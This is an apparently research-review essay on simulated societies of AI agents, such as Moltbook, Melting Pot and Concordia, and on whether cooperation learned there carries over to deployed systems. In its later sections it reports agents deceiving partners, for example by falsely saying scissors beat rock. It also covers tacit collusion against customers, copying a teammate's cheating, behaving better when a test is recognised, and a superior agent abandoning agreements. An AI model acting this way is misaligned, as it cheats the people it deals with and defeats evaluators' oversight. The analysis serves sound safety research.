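The finding about the six themes is weaker than it appears because Li could classify the posting pattern of only four of the first authors. Just 15.3% of classifiable agents looked autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous-looking ones about half the time.

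The classification is also uncertain, because Li had no agents of known status to check it against. The main check used a shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that autonomous ones did. Li also reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

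The evidence of human involvement is firmer. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and a security hole let people post as any agent. Four accounts, which often commented within seconds of one another, wrote almost a third of the comments that Li first collected. Agents often wrote about "my human", but the site's instructions had suggested that they share something they had done for "your human". Someone who saw only the posts could easily have mistaken the phrase for a custom the agents had developed.

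Other studies disagree about how social the agents were. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that communities developed their own norms and that agents objected when others broke them. This resembles the norms and sanctions in earlier experiments. However, researchers could not control who was prompting the agents, and objecting to bad posts is common in the forums that language models learned from. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities.

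By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the agents' social dynamics differ starkly from those of humans, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may be a thin imitation of human behaviour without sustained exchange. These findings are compatible, because a site can have a human-looking distribution of popular posts even if its members rarely respond to each other. In Li's data, about 1% of the links formed when one agent commented on another's post were mutual, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks.

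### Studying AI societies for their own sake

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a valid society of AI agents should have. Each agent must have objectives that it can pursue even against the group's interest, and must make its own decisions. The agents must also share rules and governance, and many of them must interact over a long period. By this standard, no valid AI society exists yet. Moltbook is large enough, but outsiders cannot tell how independent its agents are or what their objectives are.

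Lee and colleagues call for testbeds in which researchers can adjust each property and isolate its effects, which would be clearly better than watching Moltbook. But their definition of a society is awkward for research on how institutions begin, because it excludes groups that do not yet have rules. They also accept that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society becomes more complex, so researchers may still learn more from a small world with one missing feature than from a huge one.

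Some researchers want to study AI societies in their own right rather than as models of human ones, and this changes which flaws matter. Agents trained on text about property are poor subjects for studying how humans first came to respect it, but they suit a study of online markets run by AI agents, because the agents in those markets will have been trained on the same text. Sensitivity to bullet-point formatting is a problem for both kinds of study.

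### Tests for a claim of emergence

Ye and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the claim. A study that only proposes a hypothesis needs few, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one meant to guide policy needs the most. A study that claims a feature of the environment caused an institution to emerge should pass these tests:

1. The researchers list everything they supplied, including goals, hints and example phrases, and the institution is not on the list.
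2. They define the institution in advance by what agents do, with a measure that can fall as well as rise.
3. They remove the proposed cause and leave everything else alone, using at least ten separate populations with it and ten without, and more if the difference is small.
4. The result survives changes that should not matter, such as the layout of a prompt. The researchers also try other learning algorithms or families of language model, and limit the claim to those where it holds.
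5. Language-model agents stop the behaviour when it no longer has any benefit, as Zhang and Shang's agents largely stopped transferring energy once energy was only symbolic.
6. The institution lasts well beyond its first appearance, including after newcomers replace some of the original agents.
7. The explanation correctly predicts a new result, preferably with human players in the same world.

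## Would cooperation learned in a simulation carry over to advanced AI?

Even an experiment that passed all seven of those tests would only explain why agents cooperated in one simulated world. Many researchers who build these worlds hope that agents trained in a society that rewards cooperation, or that at least passed a test in one, will keep cooperating once deployed. An AI system that negotiates contracts or trades electricity will meet partners, situations and incentives to defect that its designers never thought of. Training would help there only if it gave the system a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to cooperate that persists when all of these change.

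### Why raise agents together

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that an agent learning alone soon runs out of things to learn. Their example is a player trying to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the exercise becomes Go, which has kept people busy for thousands of years. Whenever one player improves, the other faces a new problem. Leibo and colleagues called this self-generated series of problems an autocurriculum. They expected the difficulties of acting together to produce one as well, with whole groups innovating by creating new institutions. They also warned that the series can repeat itself without producing anything new, as in rock-paper-scissors.

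*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, set out a broader agenda, listing four abilities that cooperative agents would need: understanding others, communicating, making commitments that hold, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. *Melting Pot 2.0* combined the two lines of thought. It suggested that groups of agents might "form their own artificial civil society" during training, because each obstacle to cooperation would push them to develop the social skills to overcome it.

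The plan had changed by 2024, when Leibo and colleagues observed in their theory of appropriateness that the most powerful AI systems came from imitating human text rather than from reinforcement learning. They also doubt that living together requires shared goals. Members of real societies disagree permanently but get along because they have ways of settling conflicts and a shared sense of what is appropriate in each setting. For example, an AI assistant for fantasy writers may describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. On this view, a fixed habit of cooperating would be less useful to a deployed system than the ability to work out what a particular community expects of it.

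### Strangers on a familiar map

A test of whether cooperation carries over should first change the other agents that the trained agent interacts with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explained why with the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, or most of the traffic. The cars have to work in either case and must not cause chaos if every car on the road behaves the same way.

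The original Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 tests. Researchers first train a population of agents in a game, for a billion steps in the 2021 experiments. They then switch learning off and put some of the agents back into the same game with bots they have never met. Trained agents outnumber the bots in some tests and are outnumbered in others, and a few tests fill every place with copies of a single agent. The designers gave the bots particular habits. One bot in Clean Up, for instance, cleans the river only if others are cleaning. The score is the average reward of the m trained agents:

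score = (1/m) · Σᵢ Rᵢ

The tests covered three learning algorithms. Except in games of pure competition, each had a selfish version and a "prosocial" version, whose agents learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. Agents often did much worse with strangers than with the partners they had trained with. In a stag hunt, where players do best by cooperating but a player who tries it alone does badly, two of the prosocial populations matched their selfish counterparts during training but fell closer to the level of random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so a defector could exploit them. Prosocial agents scored lower overall than selfish ones, but in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than chance.

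Fixed divisions of labour were brittle too. In a game about chemical reactions, one population did well together but poorly when a test filled the world with copies of a single agent, because some members had specialised and depended on others to do the rest.

The score has a weakness as a measure of cooperativeness because it leaves out how the unfamiliar bots fare. An agent that takes advantage of them can score very well. Leibo and colleagues also recorded the bots' rewards in an appendix, where the order of the agents tended to reverse, with the bots usually earning more alongside prosocial agents. Similarly, the owner of a fleet of self-driving cars might rate the fleet quite differently from the other drivers on the road.

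Scores can also mislead because researchers rescale them, usually so that random play gets 0 and an agent trained specially for the test gets 1. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes a game called Coins, where picking up a coin of the partner's colour takes points from the partner. Suppose random play earns −100, the specially trained agent earns 20, and an agent that never cooperates earns 0. The uncooperative agent's rescaled score is then 100/120, or about 0.83. Something similar happened in the actual results, where scores looked strong even though no method had learned to cooperate.

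Training with more varied partners may help. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that trained without human data, practising the cooking game Overcooked with a diverse set of artificial partners, and then worked well with people. This result concerns coordination, since players who share a score have no reason to cheat each other. A more relevant finding in the same paper is that agents with differing degrees of concern for others developed more general policies in social dilemmas than agents from uniform populations.

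### A contest for language models

Language models are trained on text about many kinds of people and might cope better with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this with agents from 25 teams. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and instructions.

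Teams practised on public scenarios in which friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers considered a strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, or contestants in a reality show played short dilemmas. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with different times, places and characters. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did clearly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored markedly higher in practice, which is the same overfitting seen in Melting Pot.

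Some of the low scores had little to do with willingness to cooperate. Agents lost track of their goals, and the model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Far more capable models exist now and would probably do better. But even a perfect score would be ambiguous. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent does well if, and only if, it finds opportunities for mutual gain, and a thoroughly selfish agent with enough skill would find them too. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, a skill that is also needed to swindle people.

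### From one game to another

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in the same game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied whether training in one game carries over to others. They fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion parameters on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards based on moral views. One version lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another received a utilitarian reward equal to the two players' combined payoff. They then tested the models in four other games with different payoffs.

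The version trained on the rule against betraying a cooperator also followed it in the other games. The utilitarian version kept cooperating even where this lowered the combined payoff, so it had apparently learned to choose the cooperative action rather than to work out which action helps most. Some of what the models had learned was probably tied to particular words, because swapping the action labels also changed their behaviour.

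*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too alike to prove that anything general carried over. That seems right, since all of them are repeated two-player games with a small table of payoffs, very different from a negotiation over a supply contract. Experiments with larger models don't settle the question either. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, calculated from a formula for either a selfish or a moral player. Because the same procedure is used for both, any success shows that the model can be steered but tells us little about which disposition would last.

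Recent models are better at applying a known norm in a new place. In the hidden-norm tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time on the floor plan where it had learned the norm and 51.3% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Networks trained from scratch succeeded between 8% and 13% of the time on the familiar plan and only 2% elsewhere. The ability to learn norms transferred much less well, as the small model that practised on related norms showed.

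### What further training can undo

Cooperation learned in a simulation might not last, because developers keep training their models and later training may reward something else. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games, with each agent learning from its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than mutual defection would give. By the end of training, all of them played greedily in all three games, losing whatever cooperative behavior they had picked up from human text.

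In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each sends one message, then both claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If both players claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 points per player. If they tell the truth about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take everything, they average 50.

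Piche and colleagues compared agents trained on their own reward, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage, A₂:

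A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

The sum measures how well the agent has been doing lately, γ discounts by time, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose an action sets the agent back by 1 and helps its partner by 3, and βγ = 1. If the recent sum is +2, the total is −1 + 6 = 5, and training encourages the action. If the recent sum is −2, the total is −1 − 6 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help its partner while their recent interactions have gone well for it, and to stop when they haven't.

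| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

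Agents trained on the summed reward did almost perfectly with each other but very badly against a greedy partner, much like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints encourage models to cooperate but can make them easier to exploit. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat even the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was running with little reasoning, sometimes by falsely telling it that scissors beat rock.

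The reciprocating agents competed successfully, and a new learner trained against them learned that cooperating worked best. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs ended up producing malformed text.

The last row of the table shows that the reciprocating agents took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. Results varied a lot between runs, but the gap was wider in a version of the game without messages, at 134 points to 103. So even the most robust training in this study produced agents that treated a partner better if it could retaliate.

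### Manners without an enforcer

That raises an old worry that good behaviour which rests on sanctions may stop when the sanctions do. Language models do respond to incentives, as Tewolde and colleagues found when contracts got models that usually defected to cooperate.

The prospects are better for networks trained from scratch. A policy does not recalculate the odds of punishment at every step, so it can keep to a rule out of something like habit. Köster's trained berry-pickers, for example, still avoided the poisonous berry when they were alone with it, but their learning was switched off at the time. An agent that kept learning in a world without enforcement would eventually eat a forbidden berry, go unpunished, and learn to stop following the rule. Losing a harmless taboo this way would do no damage, but losing a norm against theft would.

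Defenders of the programme can reply that deployed agents will also face sanctions from customers, courts and the companies that run them. This is a fair answer, but it relies on the rules around the agent rather than the agent's disposition to cooperate. Researchers could test how much of the cooperation is habit by ending the sanctions after training, telling only half of the agents, and tracking both groups as they continue to learn.

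### An agent that needs nobody

Most of the cooperation in these simulations is among equals who need one another. An AI system that far surpasses people might not need them, and the theory of repeated games gives a rough idea of how much that matters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation needs at least a 50% chance of another round, assuming a player gets only 1 per round once cooperation has broken down. If one player becomes capable enough to earn 2.5 per round alone, its threshold rises to 80%. Once it can earn 3 or more alone, losing its partner is no threat, however long the relationship might have lasted. A crude case of this occurred in Perolat's orchard, when the only agent with a beam drove the other eleven off its ground.

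People might keep powerful systems dependent on them by controlling electricity, computing hardware and legal permissions, but this works only as long as a system cannot get those things some other way. Or designers could give agents a concern for others that doesn't depend on need, like the built-in guilt that got the river cleaned in Clean Up. If that concern can be made to last, it fully answers the objection. The main difficulty is then instilling it, and societies of mutually dependent equals are poorly suited to testing whether it would survive without the dependence. A better test would be to make one simulated agent steadily stronger than the rest and watch for when it stops honouring its agreements.

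### Cooperation against outsiders

A third idea is to let several AI systems of similar strength restrain one another, which assumes that they won't join forces. Two sellers who both keep their prices high, for example, are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high, 5 if it alone cuts its price, and 1 if both cut. These payoffs leave out the customers, who pay the higher prices. Training that makes agents better at reciprocity would also make such a cartel more stable.

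*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists tacit collusion among trading agents in an energy market as a risk. The paper studies scenarios and reports no experiments, so it makes the danger plausible but does not measure it. Dafoe and colleagues had already acknowledged in their research agenda that groups can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities involved are closely related to coercion.

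Researchers can at least design simulations to measure this kind of harm. If they include customers as players in the game, they can record how the customers fare, as Leibo and colleagues did for the bots in Melting Pot. This works only if the designers have thought of everyone who might get hurt.

### When the local custom is bad

An agent that adapts well to a community will also learn its bad behaviour. In one of the *Melting Pot 2.0* tests, four agents that like red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones, and the newcomers do best by accepting green. This is harmless with berries, but the test would reward the same flexibility if the twelve bots were poisoning a river. Leibo and colleagues concede in their theory of appropriateness that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat themselves.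 Darius and colleagues imagine AI agents in social welfare whose norms amount to an unofficial system for scoring people.

Firm limits on which customs an agent will follow are the natural safeguard, and Claude Opus 5.5 kept to such limits in Vaid's experiments, but they also tend to make an agent less adaptable. An evaluation that includes only harmless customs will favour agents that conform to anything, so it should also include some harmful customs and give credit for refusing them.

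### When the model recognises a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a capable model may know that it is being tested. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A village of ten characters with energy accounts, or a game about coins and rock-paper-scissors, is not hard to recognize as a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when their written reasoning mentioned that they were probably being tested.

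As a precaution, Piche and colleagues left out the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called its two actions A and B. This makes it harder for a model to reproduce a textbook answer, but the model could still detect that the situation is artificial. Evaluators can make their tests look more like real work and compare the results with records of what the same model does in deployment. Even then, bad results deserve more weight than good ones, because cheating a partner in a test shows that a model is capable of it, while good behaviour may only mean that the model detected the test.

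### Training ground, test or source of rules

The case for using simulated societies as a training ground is the weakest. Agents overfit to their partners, and moral training has carried over mainly to games much like the original. The models in the main experiments were also very small by current standards, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Training with varied partners and training for reciprocity both look promising. But the most practical lesson so far is that training language models against each other, each for its own reward, may destroy cooperative habits they already had.

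These simulated worlds have proved useful for finding faults in agents. Melting Pot exposed agents that looked cooperative only because they had never met a defector, and the greedy 7-billion-parameter model exposed a weakness in a much larger one. None of these tests could show that an agent is safe to trust, because none varies partners, situations and incentives together.

The evidence best supports using simulations to suggest rules for deployed agents. Behaviour in the simulations depended heavily on the rules, often more than on anything about the agents. Contracts greatly improved the results of models that otherwise defected, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents removed fewer innocent competitors when a false report reduced the accuser's influence. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could test either measure on a small share of transactions, without relying on agents retaining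 what they learned in a simulation. However, such rules need an enforcer that the agents cannot overpower or talk out of enforcing them.
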